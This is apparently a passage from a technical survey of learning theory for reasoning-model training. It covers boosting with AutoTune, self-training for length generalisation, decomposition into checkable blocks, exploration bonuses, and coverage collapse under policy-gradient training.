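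The analysis starts with supervised training, where a teacher provides a correct worked solution to any prompt on request and a checker tests final answers. Worked solutions are much harder to obtain than checks. In the main theorem, the models are deterministic, each prompt has one correct answer, and the class of possible models includes one that is always right. The Natarajan dimension $D$ measures the complexity of this class and is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of models. Ordinary fine-tuning on randomly drawn prompts needs on the order of $D/\varepsilon$ worked solutions to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, and in the worst case no method that fixes its prompts in advance can do much better.

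AutoTune trains one model per round, in these steps:

1. Take a fresh batch of prompts, let all the models trained so far answer each one, and use the checker to count the correct answers.
2. Keep each prompt with a probability that depends on this count.
3. Stop once there are enough prompts for a new model to reach 75% accuracy on prompts selected in this way, which takes on the order of $D$ prompts.
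4. Ask the teacher for worked solutions to these prompts only, and train a new model on them.
5. After the last round, answer new prompts by a vote among all the models.

The probability in step 2 is proportional to the chance that the new model's vote will decide the outcome. AutoTune calculates this chance as if each later model will be right three quarters of the time, independently of the others. With 11 rounds, for example, six correct votes guarantee a correct result.

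| Correct votes so far | Chance of keeping the prompt in round 5 | Chance of keeping it in round 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 83% | 0% |
| 2 | 37% | 0% |
| 3 | 9% | 100% |
| 4 | 1% | 67% |
| 5 | – | 11% |
| 6 or more | – | 0% |

In round 5, the selection favours prompts that all the earlier models got wrong. By round 9, it excludes prompts that already have a safe majority, as well as those with two or fewer correct votes, which the three remaining models can't bring up to six.

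The proof tracks a forecast of the share of prompts that the final vote will get wrong. With 11 rounds, the forecast starts at 3.4%, the chance that at most five of 11 independent models are right if each is right three quarters of the time. The forecast doesn't rise in any round where the new model reaches 75% accuracy on its selected prompts, and after the last round it equals the actual error. The starting forecast falls exponentially as the total number of rounds increases, so a number of rounds proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is enough. If a round can't collect enough prompts to train on, few prompts are still undecided, so even a bad model does little harm.

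AutoTune therefore needs on the order of $D$ worked solutions, times logarithmic factors. Lowering the target error from 10% to 0.1% means ordinary fine-tuning needs about 100 times as many worked solutions, but it only triples the number of AutoTune rounds. AutoTune still needs about $D/\varepsilon$ prompts and at most one check per prompt and model, so it reduces only the number of worked solutions the teacher has to write.

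The saving also applies only to final answers. A learner that must reproduce the teacher's full chain of thought again needs about $D/\varepsilon$ worked solutions, because the checker gives no information about the intermediate tokens. The method also produces a committee of models, none of which needs to be very accurate on its own, rather than a single model. For models that sample their answers at random, Rajaraman and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee of at least 60% accuracy on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. If each prompt has a unique answer, voting over repeated samples raises the accuracy.

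### The base model's quality as a starting cost

In the reinforcement learning version, the base model replaces the teacher. Rajaraman and colleagues assume that on every prompt, the base model gives the ideal model's full chain of thought a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{seq}}$. To find a solution to a prompt, the learner samples $C_{\text{seq}}$ responses from the base model, up to a logarithmic factor. It keeps those that end in a correct answer and to which the base model gives a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{seq}}$. It then fits a new model to these responses, as in rejection fine-tuning.

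Doing this for all the $D/\varepsilon$ prompts that ordinary training needs costs on the order of $DC_{\text{seq}}/\varepsilon$ responses. With AutoTune's selection, each round trains on only about $D$ prompts, so the expensive search happens about $D$ times per round. The learner also has to run its current models on about $D/\varepsilon$ prompts to find out which ones they fail, but this takes only one response per model. The total is on the order of

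$$D\,C_{\text{seq}}+\frac{D}{\varepsilon}.$$

They call the first term a burn-in cost because it hardly depends on the target accuracy. The table shows the number of responses per unit of $D$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| $C_{\text{seq}}$ | Target error | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10,000 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| $10^6$ | 1% | $10^8$ | about $10^6$ |
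| $10^{20}$ | 1% | $10^{22}$ | about $10^{20}$ |

Selection saves at most a factor of $C_{\text{seq}}$ or $1/\varepsilon$, whichever is smaller. It makes a good base model much easier to improve, but does not make it feasible to improve a hopeless one.

These numbers are counts of generated responses only. Each round also requires finding the model in the class that best fits the selected solutions, which nobody can guarantee for a large neural network.

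After training, the committee answers a new prompt with one response per model and no checker. But if $C_{\text{seq}}$ is small enough for training to be feasible, repeated sampling with a checker would also have found the solutions, so this is still sharpening.

Rajaraman and colleagues see filters like the one in DAPO as rough versions of their method, AutoTune. But DAPO's filter drops a prompt when every sample in its group fails, while AutoTune in its early rounds favors prompts that its models fail to solve and keeps sampling the base model until it has probably found a solution.

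### Why this doesn't get around the barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu state their lower bound in terms of the likelihood quantile, and it applies to any algorithm that learns from outcome rewards. The burn-in cost is consistent with this bound. If the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{seq}}$ on every prompt, its likelihood quantile is at least $1/C_{\text{seq}}$ for every $\varepsilon$. The base models in the lower bound have quantiles that drop to an exponentially small value, so their $C_{\text{seq}}$ is exponentially large, and so is their burn-in cost.

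The two upper bounds have the same form. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's better method needs about $(1/Q+1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ reward queries, where $Q$ is the likelihood quantile at the target error and $\gamma$ is the margin. Replacing $1/Q$ with $C_{\text{seq}}$ and $1/\gamma^2$ with $D$ gives the formula above. Both methods try the current model first and search with the base model only where the current model fails. The lower bound shows that the first term is unavoidable in the worst case.

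Prompts without coverage can also undermine the selection. Suppose the base model has no realistic chance of solving 10% of prompts, and the first four of 11 models have solved all the others. By the probabilities in the table, the prompts without coverage make up about 90% of those selected in round 5. Sampling finds no solutions to them, so no new model can be expected to reach 75% accuracy on that selection, and the proof no longer applies. However, Rajaraman and colleagues prove a version of the method without selection for a base model that lacks coverage on a small share of prompts. They write that their filtering approach "simply gives up" on such prompts.

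AutoTune doesn't benefit from transfer the way the 20-step example did, because it always draws its training solutions from the original base model. Even if the newer models are much better at each step, AutoTune never uses them to search for solutions to harder prompts.

*Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (Nishikawa and Suzuki, 2026) shows how much a learner can gain by sampling from its updated policy instead of the original model, though with a more informative reward. The reward has many levels, and each becomes visible only once a response has solved the ones before it. The learner can also measure the average reward of a partial response. If it keeps sampling from the original model, the deeper levels are exponentially rare, and its shortfall from the best possible reward can shrink as slowly as logarithmically in the number of observations. If it samples from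 its updated policy, the shortfall shrinks polynomially. The gains come from a graded reward that reveals partial progress, which an all-or-nothing outcome reward doesn't do. They don't come from transfer, since the rewards of different prompts are unrelated.

Outcome rewards alone can lower the burn-in cost only if training on easier problems improves the model's chances on harder ones. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) achieves this for step-by-step computations that the learner can split into shorter problems. The base model then needs coverage only of the short pieces.

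## Longer problems than any in training: self-training and decomposition

A model generalises in length if it solves problems that are longer than any it was trained on but use the same operations. For example, it might train on card shuffles of up to five moves and then follow a shuffle of fifty. This differs from learning a new combination of skills, as when a model trains on some shuffles made only of swaps and others made only of reversals, then follows short shuffles that mix the two. Harder problems often demand both abilities, and a later section covers experiments that separate them.

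When training progressed from short problems to long ones, the training mixture included the long problems, and a checker scored the model's answers to them. In self-training, the model labels longer problems itself, so no checker is needed. Decomposition still uses an outside source of correct answers, but applies it to short pieces of the long problem.

### Following a state through a list

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which the model tracks a changing value. Each problem gives the value of $x_0$ and lists $L$ clauses of the form $x_1=g_1(x_0)$, $x_2=g_2(x_1)$ and so on, where every $x$ is a variable name and every $g$ an operation. The model writes the value of $x_1$, then $x_2$, up to $x_L$. For each new value, it must find the clause that holds the next operation and the clause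 that holds the current value. Both contain the name of the current variable, so the model can find them by matching names, regardless of their positions.

The model is a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. The feed-forward layer first learns to apply single operations. It is then frozen while the attention layer learns to find the right clauses in two-step lists. The correct values come with the problems, so both stages are supervised and use neither a checker nor a reward.

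The results depend on the kind of operation. In a simply transitive task, exactly one operation leads from any given value to any other. For example, a dial with six positions can be turned by zero to five notches. In a symmetry task, the operations are all the rearrangements of $n$ objects, and the model tracks the position of one object. With five objects, 24 of the 120 rearrangements move an object from one given place to another.

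For simply transitive tasks, a model trained on one and two steps solves lists of up to about $d^{c^*}$ steps, where $d$ is the vocabulary size and $c^*$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Solving a list means that the average accuracy per step, given correct earlier values, is within $1/\text{poly}(d)$ of 100%. For symmetry tasks, the model solves lists only up to a constant multiple of the training length. Theorem 1.2 states this as a limit, but the formal version, Theorem 5.1, proves only that the model succeeds at twice the training length, not that it fails beyond that.

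If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer of fixed depth also provably needs a chain of thought to solve the symmetry task for long lists when there are five or more objects.

### How attention thins out

As in the relay, a longer list dilutes attention. The irrelevant clauses all get about the same small score, so the odds of attention going to them grow in proportion to their number. A list of $L$ steps contains $L$ irrelevant clauses when the model writes the second value. The table shows how the share of attention on irrelevant clauses grows from two starting points.

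| Length of list | Stray attention if it is 1% at length 2 | Stray attention if it is 0.01% at length 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 16 | 7.5% | 0.08% |
| 64 | 24% | 0.3% |
| 1,024 | 84% | 4.9% |

On simply transitive tasks, training reduces stray attention to about $d^{-c^*}$, which is why the reach is about $d^{c^*}$. On symmetry tasks, Huang and colleagues can prove only that stray attention falls below a small constant. They attribute the difference partly to distractors, which are clauses whose operation happens to turn the current value into the correct next one. Attending to a distractor still gives the right answer, so training does little to discourage it. The feed-forward layer also learns less balanced weights for operations and values on symmetry tasks, which makes it harder to balance attention between the two relevant clauses.

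### Doubling the length with self-made labels

A model that can reach only twice its training length can go much further if it trains again at each new length. After training on two-step lists, the model solves four-step lists. It labels new four-step lists with its own greedy answers, trains on them, then solves eight-step lists, and so on. Eight rounds of self-training extend the range from 4 steps to 1,024. Theorem 1.3 shows that about $\log d$ rounds reach the longest lists the vocabulary allows. After the initial supervised training, the method uses no outside labels, checker or reward.

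In self-training, the model can train on its own mistakes. Suppose it starts at length 5 with an error rate of 0.01% per step. If this rate stays constant, the share of lists containing a mistake grows only because the lists get longer. If each round of training on flawed labels also doubles the rate, self-training soon collapses.

| Doublings | Length | Flawed lists, constant error rate per step | Flawed lists, error rate doubles each round |
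|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 40 | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 160 | 1.6% | 40% |
| 7 | 640 | 6.2% | 99.97% |

This collapse does not happen in the proof because the model trains on labels that contain no mistakes. At the end of each round, stray attention is below a small constant, and doubling the length of the list at most doubles that attention. If it rises from 1% to 2%, for example, the correct value is still by far the most likely, so greedy decoding picks it. The new labels are therefore the same ones an outside teacher would have supplied, and training on them reduces stray attention again before the next doubling. The self-training loss also covers only the second value in each list, so the proof requires the first two labels to be correct but not the whole chain. The other clauses only train the model to ignore irrelevant material.

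Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, had already seen both outcomes in practice. They trained a model with 14 million parameters on correct additions of up to 16 digits, with the digits in reverse order. They then lengthened the problems by one digit per round, each time adding 50,000 problems that the model had labelled itself. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 100 digits without any label filtering. On multiplication and on finding paths through mazes, errors accumulated and unfiltered self-training failed. They got it to work by filtering labels by length or by majority vote, neither of which needs the correct answer.

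These results support bootstrapping, in which a model extends its own range, but they aren't theorems about outcome rewards. Adding a checker to the doubling scheme would hardly change the training data, since nearly every label is already correct. REINFORCE without a baseline should then behave much like self-training, while GRPO would make almost no progress, because it gets no training signal from groups in which every answer is correct. The improvement comes from continued training on answers the model already gets right, which makes its attention sharper than those problems require.

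The final model solves lists that are much too hard for the model at the end of supervised training. But that earlier model would also solve them if queried one step at a time, as in the 20-step example.

### Experiments up to 160 steps

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on the six-position dial and on rearrangements of five objects. They trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads on five-step lists with correct answers. In testing, the model had to write every value itself, so an early mistake could spoil later steps. It was nearly perfect on the dial up to 160 steps, but its accuracy on rearrangements dropped much sooner. Three rounds of self-training, at 10, 20 and 40 steps, then made it nearly perfect on rearrangements up to 160 steps too.

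The self-training result is strong, since the last round used lists only a quarter as long as the longest ones in the test. The reason for the original gap between the two tasks is less clear. A random operation gives the correct next value one time in six on the dial and one in five on rearrangements, so distractors are almost equally common in both. The tasks also differ in size, with 6 operations on the dial and 120 rearrangements. A cleaner comparison would use the 120 rearrangements in both tasks and have the model track all five objects in one of them, which makes that task simply transitive.

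The attention measurements only partly match the theory. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the clauses, attention still went to those with the matching variable name, as predicted. In longer lists of rearrangements, attention to the correct operation weakened towards the end, while on the dial it stayed fairly even. Attention to the current value showed the opposite pattern, weakening on the dial without any visible loss of accuracy.

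### Cutting a long problem into blocks

In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman and colleagues study a similar task but keep an outside source of correct answers. A problem gives a starting state $s_0$ and $T$ symbols, and an unknown rule $\pi^*$ updates the state with each symbol, $s_t=\pi^*(s_{t-1},w_t)$. The learner must predict $s_T$. Because every step applies the same rule to only the current state and the next symbol, any block of $\tau$ steps is a short problem of the same kind. A model that solves blocks can solve the whole problem by using its answer to each block as the starting state for the next.

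If the model is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of blocks, chaining $L=T/\tau$ of them gives an error rate of at most $L\varepsilon_0$. With 25 blocks, a 1% error rate per block keeps the total at or below 25%. If the rate per block were 25% and errors were independent, the model would solve fewer than one problem in a thousand.

Training the block model to higher accuracy in the ordinary way saves no labels. To reach an error of $1/(4L)$, it needs about $DL$ blocks with $\tau$ labelled states each, where $D$ is the Natarajan dimension. That is about $DT$ labels, as many as direct training needs. Boosting, the selection method from the previous section, reaches the same accuracy with about $D\tau+DL$ labels, which is smallest at $\tau=\sqrt T$. For a problem of 10,000 steps, that is $200D$ labels instead of $10{,}000D$.

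Rajaraman and colleagues then cut the blocks into smaller blocks, and continue down to single steps. Chaining multiplies the error by up to $L$ at each level, and boosting brings it back down before the next level. By Theorem 3.4, the number of labels then grows as

$$2^{\tilde O(\sqrt{\log T})},$$

which is slower than any power of $T$. A learner that labels every state in each chain it uses, or only the final states, needs on the order of $DT$ labels in the worst case. The advantage over a single round of cutting may appear only at enormous lengths, though. Even if the unspecified exponent in their bound were 1, the full recursion would not beat $\sqrt T$ until $T$ was around $10^{24}$.

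In this version, a supervisor labels the training data by giving the correct state at any step the learner asks about, and there is no reward. The learner has to take its blocks from inside long problems, because later blocks may start from states that rarely occur at the beginning. To keep the training examples independent, it takes at most one block from each problem. It first finds the blocks that are useful for training, then picks one of them at random. If only one block in 100 were useful, picking a block at random before testing would miss the useful one 99% of the time.

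### A checker instead of a supervisor

The reinforcement learning version replaces the supervisor with a base model and a checker. The checker takes a starting state, a stretch of symbols and a guess at the final state, and accepts the guess if it is correct. The base model needs reasonable coverage only of blocks of length $B$. Training has four parts:

1. The learner samples answers to the first block until the checker accepts one, starts the second block from that state, and continues to the end of the problem.
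2. It trains a block model on selected blocks, with the same sampling and filtering of base-model responses as in the previous section.
3. It combines several block models by boosting and chains the result to full length.
4. It boosts several of these full-length models to reach the target accuracy.

Let $1/C_{\text{ans}}$ be the base model's lowest probability of reaching the correct final state of a block, and $1/C_{\text{seq}}$ its lowest probability of writing the whole block correctly. By Theorem 4.2, the number of checks needed for a final error of $\varepsilon$ is on the order of

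$$\frac{D}{\varepsilon}+\frac{T}{B}\,D\,C_{\text{ans}}+D\,C_{\text{seq}}.$$

The number of blocks $T/B$ only multiplies the middle term. In direct training, the resources needed depend on coverage of the full problem, so the number of blocks can appear as an exponent.

The table applies these formulas to a base model that gets each step right half the time, with blocks of four steps and a target error of 1%. We assume that a wrong chain never reaches the right state, so both coverage numbers are 16. The entries are checks per unit of $D$, omitting constants and logarithms.

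| Steps | Direct training | Selecting hard problems, no blocks | Blocks of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about $10^8$ | about $10^6$ | 196 |
| 100 | about $10^{32}$ | about $10^{30}$ | 516 |

Much of this reduction comes from the checker. Checking each block's final state amounts to a process reward every $B$ steps. The reward covers every step when $B=1$. When $B=T$, it is an ordinary outcome reward, and the computation needed is exponential again. The first part of the method solves a 20-step problem in about 80 checks without any training. After training, the model can answer new problems without a checker.

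### When the blocks exist and can be checked

The theorem requires the state to contain everything from the past that matters for the future. Rajaraman and colleagues loosen this requirement by allowing a state to be a whole block of tokens, but their trained models can still condition only on the current state. The theorem therefore does not cover an ordinary transformer, which attends to all earlier tokens. The rule must also be deterministic and the same at every step.

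The checker has to work on problems that start partway through a longer one. This is easy when the task is to trace a computer program, since an interpreter can report the values of all variables after any line. It is harder for competition mathematics, because the answer key usually gives only the final number and two correct solutions may share no intermediate results.

The coverage requirement applies to the worst block, not the average one. If the base model almost never performs one of the operations correctly, every block containing it has poor coverage, and shortening the blocks doesn't help. Decomposition can extend the base model's existing skills to much longer problems, but training still has to find each missing operation by sampling.

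## Exploration bonuses and the preservation of rare solutions

Ordinary policy-gradient methods can find a missing operation only by sampling it from the current policy, and their objective gives no credit for trying something new. A wrong answer earns 0 whether the model is giving it for the first time or the thousandth.

An exploration bonus rewards novelty by changing the reward for a response $y$ to $r(x,y)+c\,b(x,y)$, where $b$ is large for responses unlike those already seen and $c$ sets the bonus's weight. Even when every response in a GRPO group is wrong, the bonuses usually differ, so the group still produces a gradient.

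An exploration bonus might help the model reach solutions that the base model almost never produces, or it might only preserve solutions that the base model produces occasionally and that training would otherwise eliminate. Either effect raises pass@k above that of ordinary training, but only the first takes the model beyond the base model.

### Measuring novelty

The standard bonus in the theory of linear models is the elliptical bonus. It describes each response by a vector $h$ of $d$ features and compares it with the vectors $h_1,\dots,h_n$ of earlier responses:

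$$b(h)=h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h,\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{j=1}^{n}h_jh_j^\top.$$

The constant $\lambda>0$ keeps $\Sigma$ invertible. The bonus is large when $h$ points in a direction that earlier responses hardly covered, which is also where a linear reward model fitted to those responses could have the largest error.

Suppose there are two features, one for algebraic arguments and one for geometric ones, and $\lambda=1$. The model has written nine purely algebraic responses, each with features $(1,0)$, so $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1.

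| Features of a new response | Bonus after nine algebraic responses | Bonus after one geometric response as well |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, algebraic | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $(0,1)$, geometric | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| $(0.6,0.8)$, mixed | 0.68 | 0.36 |

The model has never written the mixed response, but that response still loses about half its bonus because it resembles the geometric one. If every response had its own feature, a response's bonus would depend only on its own count, with $b=1/(1+n)$ after $n$ repeats.

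A reward bonus can't directly reinforce a response that the model never samples. It can only favour the more unusual of the sampled responses, which helps if they lead towards the missing solution.

### Fewer checks, but no fewer samples

An earlier section covered the lower bound by Foster and colleagues, which shows that sampling costs grow with poor coverage. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, avoids a similar growth in the number of scored responses. It uses the elliptical measure as a filter, in two phases:

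1. For each prompt, it draws many pairs of responses from the base model. It sends a pair for scoring only if the difference between their features is new enough compared with the pairs already scored.
2. It fits a linear reward model to the scores, then samples from the base model with the probabilities tilted towards high predicted reward. Where the first phase left a prediction too uncertain, it sets the predicted difference in reward to zero. It scores the new responses, refits the model and repeats.

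With $d$ features, only a limited number of pairs can look new, however many responses the model could write. Ignoring logarithms, the number of scored responses needed is therefore on the order of $d^2/(\beta\varepsilon)$, regardless of coverage, when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the target error $\varepsilon$ is below the KL coefficient $\beta$. By contrast, online DPO, which samples from its current policy without a bonus, can need about as many scored responses as the coverage coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$, up to $e^{1/\beta}$.

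The number of samples SpannerSampling draws still grows in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}$. Its final policy also needs on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}$ samples from the base model for each answer. This is roughly as many as repeated sampling needs, but the policy uses a learned reward model in place of the checker. The algorithm is therefore useful mainly when each check takes a lot of resources.

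XPO instead explores during training, by adding a bonus to its training objective. Foster and colleagues call an algorithm proper if every response it scores is sampled directly from a policy in the class it trains. They show that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, no proper algorithm can in general both keep the number of scored responses polynomial in $d$ and $1/\beta$ and run in time polynomial in $d$ and $e^{1/\beta}$. XPO is proper, so if the conjecture holds, it has no efficient implementation for these policies.

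The proof encodes a hard logic problem, satisfying the clauses of a formula, in the features. Each useful response corresponds to a clause, and a policy's parameters correspond to a setting of the formula's variables. Unless that setting satisfies a large share of the clauses, the policy almost always gives an uninformative empty response. Finding good parameters would therefore require approximately solving the logic problem.

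SpannerSampling avoids this by discarding most samples before scoring them. A proper algorithm can also sample from the base model, but it has to score those samples, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ scores. The theorem therefore limits how many checks a trained policy can save. This limit matters less in mathematics training, where checking a final answer usually takes far less compute than generating the response.

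### Exploring one token at a time

Foster and colleagues also analyse a version that explores within a response. It depends on the token-level coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\text{cond}}=\max\frac{\pi^*_\beta(a_h\mid x,a_{1:h-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\mid x,a_{1:h-1})},$$

where the maximum runs over all prompts, positions and partial responses. In the 20-step example with one token per step, a policy that always takes the correct step has a ratio of 2 at each position. Its ratio for the whole response is $2^{20}$, or about a million.

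The multi-turn algorithm needs only polynomially many base-model queries in $C_{\text{cond}}$, the length $H$, the number of features and $1/\varepsilon$, even though it scores only complete responses. If its assumptions hold, outcome rewards can therefore lead to responses that whole-response sampling would take exponentially long to find.

The algorithm learns the last position first and works backwards, much like the hint-decreasing schedule of Bu and colleagues. It restarts the base model from partial responses and collects those whose features are informative, without being given any correct hints.

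The key assumption is that the optimal policy is a token-by-token linear softmax in known features. In effect, a linear function of a partial response's features must indicate how good each next token is, given everything that could follow. A final reward that is linear in the features doesn't guarantee this. On a combination lock, a correct partial combination looks like any other, so the features would need a separate entry for each partial combination, and $d$ would grow exponentially.

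The base model still needs token-level coverage. If it gives one necessary token a probability of $10^{-6}$, $C_{\text{cond}}$ can be about a million. A step can be a whole lemma instead of a token, but the base model then has to produce useful lemmas often enough. Foster and colleagues regard the result as a proof of concept because its other polynomial factors are much larger than SpannerSampling's.

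### Hidden states as features

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) computes the features by averaging the model's last-layer hidden state over the tokens of the response, then compressing the result to 512 dimensions with a random projection.

Tuyls and colleagues first tested the bonus without any training. For each problem, they drew a large pool of responses from a fixed model and repeatedly picked the response with the highest elliptical bonus given those already picked. On four mathematics and programming benchmarks, they report an improvement of more than 50% over random picking in the number of checks needed to find a correct answer among Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct's responses. The gains were largest on hard questions. For weak models such as Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the bonus didn't help or made results worse, probably because their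 hidden states represent the problems less well.

These gains come entirely from choosing among responses the base model had already written. Like SpannerSampling, the method reduces the number of checks but not the number of samples. This can still be valuable when each check requires laboratory work. In a test on protein sequences, which used software scores in place of laboratory work, the average number of checks fell from 240 to 6.7.

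Tuyls and colleagues also used the bonus to steer generation token by token, which removes the need for a pool. On 200 hard MATH problems, this method solved fewer problems than ordinary sampling when few samples were drawn, but more when the number of samples exceeded roughly 512 to 640. It required at least one extra pass through the model per token.

For training, they added the elliptical bonus, weighted by $c$, to the GRPO reward. $\Sigma$ covers only the current batch's responses to the same prompt, including the response being scored, so every bonus lies between 0 and 1 before weighting. Suppose all 16 responses are wrong, 15 with features $(1,0)$ and one with $(0,1)$. With $\lambda=1$, their bonuses are about 0.06 and 0.5. If GRPO then divides by the standard deviation as usual, the response with features $(0,1)$ gets an advantage of about 3.9, as much as a single correct answer among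 16 would get. The division cancels $c$, so even a small bonus has a large effect on problems where every response is wrong.

They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in this way and tested it on GSM8K, MATH and AIME 2024. Plain GRPO had higher pass@k than the base model at small $k$ but lower pass@k at large $k$. With the bonus, pass@k at large $k$ matched or exceeded the base model's. On AIME 2024, 80 samples from the model trained with the bonus did as well as 256 from the GRPO model. Another method, which gives larger rewards to unlikely responses, was slightly better than the bonus on AIME up to $k=64$ and worse after that.

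This is good evidence that the bonus preserves solutions that GRPO loses, but weaker evidence that it finds new ones. A higher pass@256 than the base model's could mean that the trained model solves problems the base model can't, or that it solves some problems once in 100 samples instead of once in 500. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by more than three percentage points.

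To test for novelty more directly, Tuyls and colleagues took one response per MATH problem from each model and measured how likely it was under the base model. Responses from the GRPO model were more likely than the base model's, which is consistent with sharpening. Responses from the model trained with the bonus were less likely, and they interpret this as a sign that training went beyond sharpening.

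But an unlikely response may be wrong, or it may be a familiar argument in unusual words. In the selection experiments, the bonus didn't help when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, and Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent responses looked novel. A stronger test would take the correct responses and measure how often the base model solves the same problems.

### Counting final answers

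*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) uses an exploration bonus that depends only on the final answer. This makes counting answers practical, because even large numbers of samples from the base model contained fewer than 50 different answers per question on average.

The first experiment compared ordinary GRPO training with repeated sampling from the same model before GRPO, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base. Both methods used the same number of samples on the training questions. GRPO found correct answers to more questions at first, but repeated sampling had solved more by the end.

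Song and colleagues found that on unsolved questions, the trained model tried fewer different answers than the base model did. If training on one question didn't affect the others, the model would still behave like the base model on any question it hadn't solved. Apparently, as it became more certain on the questions it had solved, it also became less varied on the rest. Transfer between prompts helps a model use skills from short problems on longer ones, but here it made new solutions harder to find.

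Their basic bonus is $\min\{1,1/\sqrt{N(x,a)}\}$, where $N(x,a)$ is the number of times training has produced answer $a$ to question $x$. They exclude the answer's tokens from the update so that the model can't earn the bonus just by writing odd answers. The bonus helped the model solve more training questions but did not consistently improve test results. One check is enough to show that an answer is wrong, so rewarding the model for returning to it may do more harm than good.

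Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus while its count is below four and a penalty once it is above four. Song and colleagues also tried penalising answers that repeat within the current batch. On unsolved questions, this raised the number of different answers among eight samples from 4.8 with plain GRPO to 5.4, while the version based on past counts reached only 4.9.

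The bonus based on past counts encourages the model to try new answers over the course of training, but the model could still earn it by giving the same rare answer eight times in a batch. The batch penalty prevents that repetition, though a model could avoid the penalty by giving the same eight different wrong answers in every batch. In the experiments, models trained with past counts solved more training questions, while those trained with the batch penalty had better pass@k at large $k$ by the end of training. Both methods beat GRPO on nearly all the test measures, but these stop at $k=32$, which is too few samples to show whether the trained models solve problems beyond the base model's reach.

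Final answers are also a coarse measure of novelty. Two different approaches that reach the same wrong answer count as repeats, though a measure based on hidden states might distinguish them. Trying many answers increases the chance of a lucky guess. Song and colleagues prove that exploring by answer can make the amount of exploration needed depend on the number of answers rather than the far larger number of possible chains of thought. The proof assumes that learning from one chain carries over to all others with the same answer, which is doubtful when some of those chains are sound and others are guesses.

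### How training can lose a good response

Even if the base model often gives the best response, policy-gradient training can make it extremely rare. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, call this coverage collapse and prove it for a single prompt. Their example has one best response, one that is almost as good, and about $1/\varepsilon$ worthless ones. For $\varepsilon=0.001$, it looks like this at the start:

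| Response | Reward | Base-model probability | First push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 | +0.083 |
| Second best | 0.997 | 1/3 | +0.166 |
| Each of 1,000 others | 0 | 1/2,000 | −0.00025 |

Each response has its own score (its logit), which REINFORCE changes in proportion to $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-J)$, where $J$ is the current average reward. The second-best response's score rises twice as fast as the best one's because the second-best response is twice as common. Each worthless response is so rare that its score hardly falls. The second-best response's score therefore has to rise a lot before that response outweighs the worthless ones together, and by then its score is far above the best response's.

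Average reward rises throughout this phase, so the problem does not show in the reward curve. Once the second-best response dominates, only 0.003 of reward is left to gain, and training barely increases the probability of the best response because the model almost never produces it.

Theorem 2.1 shows that, before the model settles within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward, the average number of samples needed to see the best response grows from 6 to $e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}$, up to constant factors. This is between 390 and 8,100 samples for $\varepsilon=0.001$ and more than ten billion for $\varepsilon=0.0001$. With the largest step size the theorem allows and no KL penalty, REINFORCE needs at least $4\times10^{25}$ steps for $\varepsilon=0.001$. Drawing 26 samples from the base model would find the best response more than 99% of the time.

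A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty's coefficient can be at most about $2.2\varepsilon$ if the model is to get within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, and a penalty that weak hardly pulls the model back until the best response is already very rare. The proven minimum number of steps is much lower with a penalty than without one, at about 700 for $\varepsilon=0.001$, but it is still about 60 billion for $\varepsilon=0.0001$.

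The proof uses exact gradients, so the result doesn't depend on sampling noise, but it does depend on graded rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, no KL penalty and a single prompt, the same update raises the score of every correct response and lowers the score of every wrong one, so the probability of a correct answer can't fall.

Collapse can return when the model makes the same choice across prompts. Suppose each response in the table stands for a method that the model applies to every prompt. The best method solves every prompt and the second best fails on 0.3% of them, so their average rewards are 1 and 0.997, even though each individual reward is 0 or 1. On the prompts where the common method fails, the base model succeeds one time in six, but training can make success extremely rare. Barzilai and colleagues' shortcut example fails in a similar way, except that training there never recovers.

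### What reference resets restore

Huang and colleagues prevent the collapse by penalising distance from a recent version of the model instead of the original base model. Training runs in rounds. Each round starts by making the current policy $\pi_t$ the new reference, then maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_t$. The exact solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

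This update changes the score of a response by $r/\beta$, regardless of how common the response is, so the best response gains on all the others from the first round. In the example with $\beta=1$, the best response overtakes the second-best after about 231 rounds. After 462 rounds, its probability is two thirds, and the average reward is within 0.001 of the maximum. The penalty can be strong because it only limits the change within each round, and the changes add up across rounds.

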